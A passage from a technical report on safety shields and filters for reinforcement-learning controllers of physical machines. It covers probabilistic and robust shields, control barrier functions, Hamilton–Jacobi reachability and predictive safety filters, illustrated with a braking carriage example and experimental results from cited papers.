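They propose several compromises. An optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk taken and assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on the branches that were not reached. In the four-step example, the total is 6% after the first risky action, and a second would raise it to 11.6%, so the shield blocks it. But in the left-or-right example, it allows the failing action on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those branches. It always keeps to the budget, but in their experiments it was as strict as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

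The most useful compromise builds up a list of permitted actions. It starts with only the safest actions, then goes through a record of what the task policy proposed and when. It adds a proposal if every policy the longer list would permit stays within the budget. In the left-or-right example, it would permit whichever failing action came first in the record and refuse the other. The list can grow while the policy is learning, but only between episodes, because changing it during an episode breaks the guarantee.

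The following results are for a drone model with 1,859 states, a budget of 20% and a task policy trained without regard to safety. The step-by-step shield evaluates each action separately by comparing its risk with that of the safest action available.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Proposals allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| No avoidable risk | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Step by step | 24.0% | all |
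| List built between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| List built from a record | 20.0% | 65.6% |

With a budget of 5%, the step-by-step shield was instead almost as strict as the shield that allows no avoidable risk. In a model of power management, the step-by-step shield let a policy fail 47.9% of the time when the budget was 1%. The list-based shields always stayed within the budget and handled at least 700 proposals a second on one processor core, which is fast enough for many control loops. But they can need tens of thousands of recorded choices before they become permissive, and their guarantee holds only if the transition probabilities are exact.

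### When the probabilities are unknown

Alshiekh and colleagues said the main downside of their original method was that it needed a model of which actions are unsafe. A designer who knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are can estimate the probabilities by trying each action many times and counting the outcomes. Trusting these counts too far is risky, because if no push occurs in 20 trials, the observed frequency is zero, and a shield that relies on it treats a push as impossible. A standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of a push, calculated from the same 20 trials, runs from 0 to 17%. After 1,000 trials without a push, its upper end falls to 0.4%.

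A robust shield uses the whole set of plausible probabilities, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and lets the opponent choose the worst of them:

$$\rho_h(s,a) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\rho_{h-1}(s')$$

If 20 trials of each relevant action produced no push, the estimated risk of holding speed at (4, 2) is zero using the observed frequencies and nearly 3% using the robust calculation. Even the robust figure is too low for a guarantee on the whole model, which requires every interval to be correct at once. For 95% confidence in 1,000 transitions together, the designer must widen each interval, which raises the upper end after 20 trials without a push from 17% to 41%.

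*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines such intervals with a failure budget that carries over from step to step. With each action, the task policy outputs how it will divide its remaining budget among the possible next states. The average of those shares, under the worst plausible probabilities, may not exceed the current budget. In the left-or-right example, a policy with a budget of 50% could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right, or the reverse. This split supplies the information missing in the counterexample, so the method can allow both acceptable policies.

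In tests on a media-streaming model and two games, the robust shields met their safety limits, while shields based on observed frequencies often broke them when samples were few. The robust shields earned lower reward at small sample sizes, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the limit. The measured safety rates are rough because each evaluation used 15 episodes and there were only three random seeds, but a proof also supports the robust shields. The amount of data they need is a bigger obstacle on hardware. The experiments drew up to 20,000 samples of every action in every state from a simulator, which would be impractical on a real machine where some of those samples mean driving a carriage at its end stop.

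Existing records are a safer source of data than new trials. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a robust shield from a fixed dataset and then train a policy without further trials. In a version of Pacman with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield had a higher average reward than the full set of runs without one, whatever the size of the dataset. The shield ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable, so small risks can still add up.

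A third approach updates the shield during learning. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) found that a cautious shield can block the actions that would provide the data to relax it. Their learner therefore takes a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it. This helps in simulation but is hard to justify on a machine that one bad action could wreck.

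The adaptive shield had mixed results. In a task that rewards flying close to a gravity well, final policies trained without a shield failed in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% for those trained with the adaptive shield. In an aircraft task, policies trained with the shield failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The shield had too little data about the other aircraft and mostly fell back on the least risky actions it could find.

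The horizon also mattered. In another task, the learner chose between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, and then had to follow the chosen road for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the shield let the learner take the risky road and 40.1% of episodes ended in failure, but no episodes failed with horizons of 100 steps or more.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a more careful way to relax a shield. Its algorithm uses one batch of data to propose a larger safe set and another to test it, and keeps the old shield unless the test succeeds.

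### Cutting a continuous machine into cells

A real carriage's position and speed vary continuously, so to use these methods the designer has to divide them into small cells and treat each cell as one state. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) count a cell as safe only if every underlying state in it is acceptable and a single action keeps all of them within safe cells.

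The loss can be large. The continuous carriage from the earlier example, 1.10 m from the stop at 1.8 m/s, is safe because it needs only 0.81 m to brake. A finite model might divide its speeds into bands of 0.2 m/s and its distances into cells of 0.2 m. Each cycle of full braking lowers the speed by one band, but it may also carry the carriage across a cell boundary, and in the model the carriage could then be anywhere in the next cell. In the worst case it loses a full 0.2 m per cycle, so the model requires 2.0 m for the band from 1.8 to 2.0 m/s and marks the carriage as being in danger. Using cells of 0.02 m takes ten times as many cells but reduces the requirement to 1.10 m, and the carriage just qualifies as safe. The true requirement at the top of that band is 1.00 m.

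The computer must also work out which cells each action can lead to. For machines that combine smooth motion with sudden changes such as impacts, no algorithm can do this exactly in every case. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate the machine from points spread evenly through each cell. They claim only statistical safety, because the simulations can miss a transition and the shield may then approve an unsafe action.

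*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that automates this method but leaves some important decisions to the user. For example, the user decides whether states beyond the edge of the grid count as safe. In the paper's example, where a player has to keep a ball bouncing, the shield forbids hitting a fast ball if those states count as unsafe and is more permissive if they count as safe. Users can also leave variables out of the grid to save computation, but omitting one that affects safety can make the shield unsound.

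Each extra variable multiplies the work. With four sample points per variable, a cell with two variables needs 16 simulations for each action. An arm with six joints has 12 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so each cell would need almost 17 million simulations for each action. Even ten values per variable would give a trillion cells. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the limit of the best methods at billions of states, and the 2026 experiments used far fewer, from 15 to 118,000. Tempest handles every state individually, which restricts it to small models. Uppaal Coshy can shrink the finished shield by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, but it must process the full grid first. Finite models are therefore practical for machines with a few safety-relevant variables, or for high-level decisions such as which corridor a delivery robot should take,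 but not for controlling every joint of an arm.

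## How are unsafe actions found for continuous motion?

A shield made of cells labels each cell safe or dangerous. For continuous motion, control engineers more often give each state a number that measures how safe it is. The two main methods are Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the number from a model of the machine, and control barrier functions, which use such a number to limit how fast the machine may approach danger.

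### The safety value function

The safety value function $V(s)$ is the smallest margin $g$ that occurs when a machine starts in state $s$ and acts as safely as it can from then on. If $V(s)$ is negative, even the safest behaviour ends in failure, so the safe set consists of the states where $V(s) \ge 0$.

For the carriage, the safest behaviour is full braking, and the margin is smallest when the carriage comes to rest. While it is moving towards the end stop,

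$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

which is 1.10 − 0.81 = 0.29 m when the carriage is 1.10 m away and travelling at 1.8 m/s. Most machines have no such formula, but their value functions all satisfy the same recursion:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}$$

The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest future one, and the machine picks the action that makes the smallest future margin as large as possible. A computer starts with $V = g$ and applies the right-hand side of the equation repeatedly. After $k$ passes, $V$ covers the next $k$ cycles. For the carriage, $V$ starts at 1.10 m and falls over nine passes to 0.93, 0.78, 0.65, 0.54, 0.45, 0.38, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.29 m. $V$ then stops changing because the carriage needs nine cycles to come to rest.

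An action is safe if it leads to a state where $V$ is not negative. Full acceleration would lower the carriage's $V$ to −0.09 m, so it is unsafe.

Disturbances enter as an opponent, as in the safety game for finite models:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_a \min_w V\big(f(s,a,w)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $w$ can be any disturbance within its bound. If the carriage's brakes can deliver anything from 1.8 to 2 m/s², the worst-case $w$ always reduces braking to 1.8 m/s², and $V$ falls from 0.29 to 0.20 m.

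The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory behind this at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. As Hsu and colleagues recount, Isaacs distinguished games of kind, which one side wins, from games of degree, in which the sides compete over a quantity. The safety game for a shield is a game of kind. With a value function, the same contest becomes a game of degree, and Isaacs showed that the best strategies in the game of degree also win the game of kind. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name.

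### Why the grid grows so fast

A computer usually stores $V$ at the points of a grid and interpolates between them, which can be far less wasteful than using cells. With speeds 0.2 m/s apart, the cell model demanded 2.0 m of rail for speeds just below 2.0 m/s. Interpolating between correct values at the same spacing puts the carriage's $V$ off by at most 2.5 mm, always on the safe side. Interpolation may be less safe on other machines. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) notes that interpolation errors rule out a strict guarantee on a coarse grid.

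As with cells, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the carriage needs 10,000 values for its two variables, a drone moving in a vertical plane needs 100 million for its four, and a machine with six variables needs a trillion. Each pass must also search over the actions and disturbances at every point. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, a paper from April 2026, gives nearly the same figure, so faster computers have not raised the limit much.

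### Control barrier functions

With a control barrier function, the designer starts by proposing a function $h$ that is negative throughout the failure set. The states where $h \ge 0$ are the candidate for a safe set, and the designer has to show that the machine can stay among them. (This $h$ has nothing to do with the sensor function in the control loop.)

The simplest way to keep $h$ from becoming negative is never to let it fall. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is too restrictive for most tasks. With $h = d - v^2/2b$, it would force the carriage to brake fully whenever it moved towards the stop, even from a kilometre away. The usual condition is looser:

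$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The condition allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is large, but not to fall at all at the edge, where $h$ is zero. If the condition holds at every moment, $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a positive $h$ never reaches zero. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if every state in the candidate set has at least one available action that meets the condition.

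For the carriage, acceleration $a$ changes $h$ at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v}{b}\,a = -1.8\left(1 + \frac{a}{2}\right).$$

With $h = 0.29$ and $\alpha = 5$, this rate must be at least −1.45, so $a$ can be at most about −0.39 m/s², which means the carriage must already brake. With $\alpha = 10$, the rate may go down to −2.9, and the carriage may accelerate at up to 1.22 m/s². The designer can therefore make the safety policy more permissive by choosing a larger $\alpha$.

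The safety policy then looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal $\tilde a$:

$$\min_a \; \|a - \tilde a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(s,a) \ge -\alpha h(s)$$

In many machines, forces and torques enter the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is linear in $a$. The problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that computers can solve more than 100 times a second for typical robots, according to Tonkens and colleagues. The carriage example needs no solver. If the task policy proposes 2 m/s², the safety policy returns −0.39 or 1.22 m/s², depending on $\alpha$. It leaves proposals below the limit unchanged. For an arm, the program adjusts all the joints together by the smallest total amount that satisfies the condition.

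Finding a valid $h$ is the difficult part. The distance $d$, for example, does not work for the carriage. Its rate of change is $-v$, which the present force does not affect, so once the condition fails, no action can restore it immediately. Combining valid functions can also fail. If $h_1$ protects a robot from one obstacle and $h_2$ from another, the smaller of the two may not be a barrier function, because avoiding one obstacle can mean hitting the other. Hsu and colleagues report that the known ways of constructing barrier functions tend to suit only restricted classes of machine and to scale poorly.

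### Holding an action between samples

The barrier condition assumes that the safety policy can correct the action at every instant. In practice, the policy sends a command and then waits for the next cycle. If the carriage accelerates at the permitted 1.22 m/s² for 0.1 s, it reaches 1.92 m/s with 0.914 m of rail left, but it needs 0.924 m to stop. The safety policy has therefore approved an unsafe action, because even with full braking the carriage hits the end stop at about 0.2 m/s.

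With $\alpha = 10$, the condition lets $h$ fall at 2.9 m/s, which would use up the whole 0.29 m in 0.1 s. But the carriage speeds up during the cycle, so $h$ falls faster at the end than at the start.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin that covers this effect. With the sign of $h$ used here, one of their conditions is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,h + \frac{1}{2}T\eta, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1,$$

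where $T$ is the length of a cycle and $\eta$ bounds how quickly $dh/dt$ can decrease within it. The ratio $\gamma/T$ plays the part of $\alpha$, so a 0.1 s cycle allows no value above 10. For the carriage $\eta$ is 4 m/s², which it reaches under full acceleration, and the margin is 0.2 m/s. The largest permitted acceleration drops from 1.22 to 1.00 m/s². The exact limit, from the earlier calculation of the safe actions, is 1.12, so the margin costs a little permissiveness.

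It can also leave the quadratic program without a solution. After accelerating at 1.00 m/s² for one cycle, the carriage has $h = 0.0125$ m. The condition then requires $h$ to increase, which no action can achieve while the carriage is moving towards the stop. The safety policy therefore needs a backup controller. Full braking works here because it keeps $h$ constant. The zone with no solution is 2 cm deep, and its depth is proportional to the square of the cycle time, so halving the cycle time would reduce it to 5 mm.

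Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half as large as one derived from an improved version of an earlier approach. In their simulations, a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation completed tasks that the earlier approach had made impossible.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) describes another remedy, a condition on the predicted value of $h$ at the end of the cycle, with an allowance for what happens during the cycle. This condition also works for functions like the distance $d$, whose rate of change does not depend on the current action. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations and proves that the machine stays within a slightly larger set if the sampling is fast enough. A designer who uses this method must leave a gap between the edge of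 the safe set and anything breakable.

### One function, two ways of using it

The $h$ chosen for the carriage is the same as its safety value function $V$. This choice works because $V$ does not fall when a machine takes its safest action, so there is always an action that satisfies the barrier condition. Hsu and colleagues state the general result that, where the value function is smooth, it is a valid control barrier function for the largest possible safe set.

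However, value functions often have creases, where $V$ has no single slope. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar may be equally safe swerving left or right. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, extend the barrier condition to creased functions. They prove that the functions satisfying the extended condition are exactly the continuous functions that guarantee a limited speed of approach to the edge. A value function that has stopped changing under the recursion meets the condition for every suitable choice of $\alpha$. They also show that the extension matters in practice, because no smooth barrier function can certify even the inside of a square. Their model does not include disturbances.

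The two traditions still differ in how they use the function. A reachability-based safety policy usually lets every proposal through until one would make $V$ negative, and then switches to the safest action. A barrier-based one begins to restrict the machine earlier. In discrete time, it can require

$$V(\text{next state}) \ge \beta\, V(s),$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The table shows the carriage's acceleration in m/s² when it starts at 1.10 m and 1.8 m/s and its task policy proposes full acceleration in every cycle.

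| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching at the edge | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Barrier condition, β = 0.5 | −0.37 | −1.15 | −1.54 | −1.74 | −1.85 |

With switching, the carriage brakes hard for three cycles, accelerates at full power for one and then brakes hard again. Once it reaches the last 3 cm of rail, it shuttles back and forth indefinitely, with full force in one direction for two cycles and then in the other for two. This motion, called chatter, wears gearboxes. With the barrier condition, braking builds up smoothly, but this does not by itself leave more room for error. After four cycles, $V$ is 0.03 m with switching and 0.02 m with the barrier condition. To get a larger reserve, a designer has to choose a larger $\beta$ or keep $V$ above some positive threshold.

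### Neural networks in place of the grid

For machines with more than about six state variables, researchers train a neural network to approximate $V$. There are two main ways to do this, depending on whether they have the machine's equations or only a simulator.

When the machine's equations of motion are known, the network can be trained directly on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes how DeepReach, the best-known method, does this. The training program picks states at random, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It starts at the end of the time horizon, where $V$ equals the known margin $g$, and works gradually backwards in time. The method needs no grid, but it takes many samples to locate the edge of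 the safe set and has particular trouble when a machine has many variables and complicated constraints.

Newer methods can handle much larger problems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses the discrete recursion, which does not need accurate slopes of $V$, and solves it over a series of short time windows. It reports accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 variables. It also handles a small racing car whose network receives more than 16,000 numbers describing the view from the car.

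With only a simulator, researchers can use reinforcement learning to find the value function. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, train three networks together. A safety critic estimates

$$Q(s,a,w) = \min\big\{g(s),\, V(f(s,a,w))\big\},$$

the smallest margin that will occur if the machine takes action $a$, disturbance $w$ strikes, and both sides play their best from then on. A controller learns to raise this number and an opponent learns to lower it. The opponent learns faster, so that it keeps up with each change in the controller.

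Once trained, the safety policy looks for the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$\min_w Q(s,a,w) \ge \beta\, V(s).$$

The method needs no equations of motion because the critic has already learned the consequences of each action. Searching for the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long, so an opponent network supplies it. An opponent trained against a single controller may choose weak disturbances for actions that controller would never take. Oh and colleagues therefore train the final opponent against controllers saved from many training runs.

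The method was first tested on an inverted pendulum, which has two variables, so the true safe set could be computed on a grid. The pendulum failed if it leaned more than 60° from upright. The learned safe set nearly matched the true one and was much larger than the sets from two handwritten barrier functions. All three safety policies kept the pendulum safe in 20 runs that started near the edge of their own sets, so the learned policy's advantage in this test was that it allowed more states.

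The harder test was a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The opponent could push any point on its body in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons, and a run failed if a corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. These are the results over 50 runs.

| Safety policy | Runs without failure |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Switching to a learned backup controller | 38% |
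| Learned barrier condition | 100% |

Oh and colleagues attribute the poor result for switching to its last-minute interventions, which leave no time to recover if the network is slightly wrong. The robot also chattered so much that it often made little progress. The gap is large, but the test favoured the barrier condition because the opponent in the trials was the same network that the barrier-based safety policy used to predict the worst disturbance. Fifty runs without failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence.

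### Measuring safety by the push it takes to fail

A value function in metres does not show how easily a disturbance could cause a failure. The carriage at 1.10 m and 1.8 m/s has $V = 0.29$ m, and so does one standing still 0.29 m from the stop. But a sudden push that adds 0.30 m/s would make the moving carriage hit the stop despite full braking, while the stationary one could still brake in time after a push of almost 1.08 m/s.

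*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) builds a barrier function from this second quantity. For each state, it defines $J$ as the least total disturbance that would cause a failure under a fixed backup controller. To estimate $J$, the method trains an opponent to cause failures with as little total disturbance as possible, and then trains the backup controller so that causing those failures takes more disturbance. If $J$ starts at or above a budget $D$, the safety policy guarantees that no series of disturbances totalling less than $D$ can cause a failure.

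The ordinary worst-case method limits the disturbance at each moment but lets the opponent push at that limit for ever. A bound high enough to cover a brief, strong gust therefore makes the safety policy plan for wind that strong all the time. This problem appeared in So and colleagues' simulation of a crowd, where a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to pass five agents moving at 0.9 m/s. With low bounds the worst-case method collided too often, and with high bounds it often failed to get through. Their own method balanced avoiding collisions and getting through better than the worst-case method did with any bound they tried. It also did best on hardware, where a four-legged robot had to avoid a small drone that kept turning towards it.

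A total disturbance budget works well for short shocks but poorly for persistent disturbances, such as a steady wind or brakes that are always 10% weak. Even a small constant disturbance eventually uses up the budget, after which the guarantee no longer holds.

### Repairing a value function that is nearly safe

A learned value function may be dangerously wrong in a few places even when it is right almost everywhere else. Tonkens and colleagues use the grid method to correct the learned function instead of computing a new one from scratch. Suppose a network overestimates how hard the carriage can brake and learns $h = d - v^2/5$. Under full braking, the true value function stays constant, but this one falls at a rate of $0.2v$. No action can stop the fall, so the network has overestimated how safe the state is.

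Their algorithm HJ-Patch looks for such places near the edge of the safe set and lowers $h$ there:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \Delta \cdot \min\Big\{0,\; \max_a \min_w \frac{dh}{dt}\Big\},$$

where $\Delta$ is a small time step. It then checks the neighbouring grid points and continues until nothing near the edge needs lowering. Because it only ever shrinks the safe set, each pass leaves fewer unsafe states with a safe label. A companion algorithm, RefineCBF, updates the whole grid and can also enlarge a safe set that was too cautious, but it is slower. If either algorithm runs until it stops changing, the result is safe to within the accuracy of the grid.

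The algorithms can also run while the robot is moving, to account for changes in its surroundings. In a simulation, a wheeled robot discovered obstacles as it moved. It had collisions when it used the smaller of the obstacles' separate barrier functions, and also when it recomputed the value function from scratch, because that took too long. With HJ-Patch running on an ordinary processor, it avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to run fast enough.

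On hardware, a small drone using RefineCBF avoided an obstacle hidden behind another in all 10 trials and crossed the draught from a fan in 9 of 10. Using the same algorithm without information about the hidden obstacle or the draught, it failed every time. This shows that updating the value function helps, but not that RefineCBF updates it better than another method would. The conditions were also favourable. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and the team simulated its obstacle and wind sensors and measured the fan's effect beforehand. The calculations ran on a desktop computer and involved only four state variables.

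Safety is not guaranteed while the value function is updating, so the speed of the update matters. The safety policy ran 50 times a second, but the value function updated only two to five times a second, and in the hidden-obstacle trials it took up to two seconds to settle. If an obstacle suddenly appears 0.5 m in front of the carriage's end stop, $V$ drops from 0.29 to −0.21 m, and no update can prevent the collision.

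### What the approximation gives up

The earlier induction argument for safe actions holds for an exact value function but breaks down with a neural network. The network may give a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Even where its values look reasonable, there may be no action that satisfies the barrier condition in the next cycle, which leaves the safety policy without a permitted action. Hsu and colleagues conclude that safety policies that rely on neural critics have no guarantees of their own, however useful they are in practice.

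Training against an opponent adds another gap, because a trained opponent finds only the attacks it has learned, while the exact recursion covers every disturbance within the bound. Oh and colleagues can prove robustness only to disturbance policies close to their trained one, and only if the trained policy is the worst among its neighbours. Likewise, So and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to the exact $J$ and does not automatically extend to the learned version. They have no proof that their training converges.

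More training reduces these errors but does not remove them. *ConDR* (2026) notes that a network recovers the true value function only in the limit where it satisfies the equation perfectly everywhere. Its method therefore trains the network towards a deliberately pessimistic target that labels too many states dangerous. The network can also miss this target, but a small error is then more likely to rule out safe actions than to cause a crash.

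Checks on random samples after training can restore a statistical guarantee, such as a 99% probability that a new run will stay within the predicted limits. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) stresses that a region can pass such a check and still differ greatly from the full set of states the machine could reach. A learner that keeps exploring, or an opponent that looks for weaknesses, may find states that the samples missed.

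## How can an action be checked by predicting ahead?

A safety policy can check each proposed action by predicting whether the machine could still be kept safe afterwards. The policy then does not need a description of the safe set prepared before the machine runs, such as a grid, barrier function or learned value function. The prediction starts from the present state alone, so the computation does not multiply with every extra variable as it does on a grid, and it can include an obstacle that appeared a moment ago. However, the computer has to finish the prediction before the machine needs its next command.

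### Simulating the backup controller

The simplest check relies on one backup controller. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, sets it out as follows:

1. Simulate the proposed action for one cycle.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup controller for up to $N$ cycles.
3. Accept the action if the simulated machine reaches a known safe region without failing on the way. Otherwise, let the backup controller act on the real machine.

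The known safe region can be very small. For the carriage, it can be just the states at rest in front of the end stop, with full braking as the backup. Suppose the carriage is again 1.10 m from the stop and moving at 1.8 m/s. If the task policy proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², the simulated carriage reaches 1.9 m/s with 0.915 m of rail left. It then brakes for ten cycles and halts just over 1 cm from the stop, so the safety policy accepts the action. If the task policy proposes 2 m/s², the simulated carriage hits the stop after seven cycles of braking, so the safety policy rejects the action and the real carriage brakes instead.

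Full braking stops the carriage as quickly as possible, so this check allows the same accelerations as the exact safe set, up to 1.12 m/s². With a weaker backup, the check would allow fewer accelerations. For example, if the backup braked at only 1 m/s², the check would accept no speed above about 1.5 m/s at this distance.

The earlier induction for safe actions also works here, with recoverable states in place of the safe set. A state is recoverable if the backup controller can take the machine from there to the safe region within $N$ cycles. The simulation has shown that an accepted proposal leads to another recoverable state, and after a rejection the backup moves the machine one cycle along its path to the safe region. The argument requires the machine to start in a recoverable state and the model to be exact. Bastani adds that a check that runs out of time can count as a rejection, because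 the backup is safe from the current state.

Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a learned backup that brings the pole to rest upright. The task policy, trained on runs of 200 steps, spent almost no time within the permitted angle when runs lasted 1,000 steps, while the shielded version never left it. The guarantee was still not quite complete, because Bastani calculated the safe region using a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion.

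A simulation certifies safety only for the period it covers, unless the fallback brings the machine to a state where it can remain safe. In Bastani's version, a machine that has not reached the safe region after $N$ cycles fails the check, so a short horizon only limits the machine's speed. With five cycles of braking, the carriage could never exceed 1 m/s, however long the rail. But a check that only rules out collisions within the horizon can be unsafe. With three cycles of braking, it would accept full acceleration, because the carriage would still have 0.40 m of rail left when the simulation stopped. *Policy Library CBF* (2026), which simulates several fallback policies in parallel, makes the same distinction.

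The check also works only if the surroundings behave as simulated. *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (Kiemel, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm dodging balls. If the next ball comes from a direction that the simulation did not include, a backup that passed the check can still lead to a collision. For random disturbances whose distribution is known, *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) uses sampled trajectories to estimate how far the machine may stray from its predicted path, so the safety guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

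Braking also works as the backup for robot arms among fixed obstacles. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, use a physics engine to simulate each 0.1-second motion followed by a full stop. They reject the motion if any two parts come within 1 cm of each other or a joint exceeds its torque limit. Without the check, a simulated two-armed humanoid collided in 75% of episodes when it moved randomly and in 65% when it followed a trained policy. With the check there were no collisions, although some parts came within 2 mm of each other. The 1 cm margin was needed because the physics engine tested distances only 100 times a second and the arms did not follow their commands exactly.

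### Searching for a safe plan

A single backup can be needlessly restrictive. A robot that is too close to a pillar to brake may still have room to swerve. A predictive safety filter therefore searches for a plan instead of testing a fixed one. In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the computer solves an optimisation problem in each cycle. In this report's notation, it chooses actions $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ to

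$$\min \; \|a_0 - \tilde a\|^2$$

subject to

$$s_0 = s, \qquad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i), \qquad g(s_i) \ge \varepsilon_i, \qquad a_i \in \mathcal{A}_i, \qquad s_N \in \mathcal{T}.$$

The first line keeps the first action as close as possible to the proposal $\tilde a$. The conditions require the plan to start at the present state $s$, follow the model $f$, keep a safety margin of at least $\varepsilon_i$, use only actions the motors can deliver, and end in a terminal safe set $\mathcal{T}$, where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The required margin $\varepsilon_i$ grows along the plan because predictions further ahead are less certain. The action limits $\mathcal{A}_i$ and the terminal set shrink for the same reason. The machine takes only the first action, $a_0$, and the computer plans again in the next cycle.

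A solution in one cycle guarantees a fallback in the next. With an exact model, the proof runs as follows:

1. The solver finds a plan $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ whose predicted states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ meet every condition.
2. The machine takes $a_0$ and arrives at $s_1$.
3. The remaining actions $a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$ lead from $s_1$ through $s_2, \dots, s_N$. The solver has already checked these states, so the remaining actions form a valid plan that is one action shorter.
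4. If no new plan of full length exists, the safety policy follows this shorter plan, or a better one of the same length. The same reasoning then applies to the cycle after that.
5. If no full-length plan turns up before the actions run out, the machine has reached $\mathcal{T}$, and the terminal controller takes over.

If the terminal controller also keeps the machine inside $\mathcal{T}$, its action can be added to the end of the shortened plan, so a full-length plan always exists.

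Disturbances mean the machine arrives only near $s_1$, so the allowance is necessary. Suppose wheel slip can carry the carriage up to 5 mm further than predicted in each cycle. The safety policy then requires a margin of $5i$ mm at a state $i$ cycles ahead. One cycle later, that state is only $i-1$ cycles ahead. The slip has reduced its margin by at most 5 mm, so at least $5(i-1)$ mm remains, which is what the new check requires. The rest of the old plan therefore still passes.

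This protection makes the check somewhat more restrictive. A 12-cycle plan has to end with 6 cm to spare. If the plan may slow the carriage to a halt but not reverse it, the largest permitted acceleration falls from about 1.1 to 0.5 m/s². With a 20-cycle plan, it falls to about 0.1 m/s².

Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that some controller could steer the machine back towards its plan after a disturbance, so their allowance grows more and more slowly:

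$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the allowance for one cycle, as a fraction of each limit, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly that controller corrects errors. In their simulated example, a pendulum had to swing up without going more than 5° past vertical. They used $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, which reduces the limits by 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. The pendulum learned the task in eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. They chose $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ by running simulations, so the demonstration depends on both sampling and the theorem.

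A larger terminal set can make up for a shorter horizon, and vice versa. If $\mathcal{T}$ contains only states at rest, the carriage needs a long plan to travel fast, but a plan of one action is enough if $\mathcal{T}$ contains every state with enough room to brake. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses a larger terminal set, calculated beforehand, for a miniature race car because memory and processing time limited the length of the plan.

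A search is also limited by the accuracy of its model, and a solver tends to find plans that rely on the model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses several neural networks as the model and requires the plan to stay where the networks' predictions agree.

### When the solver is late

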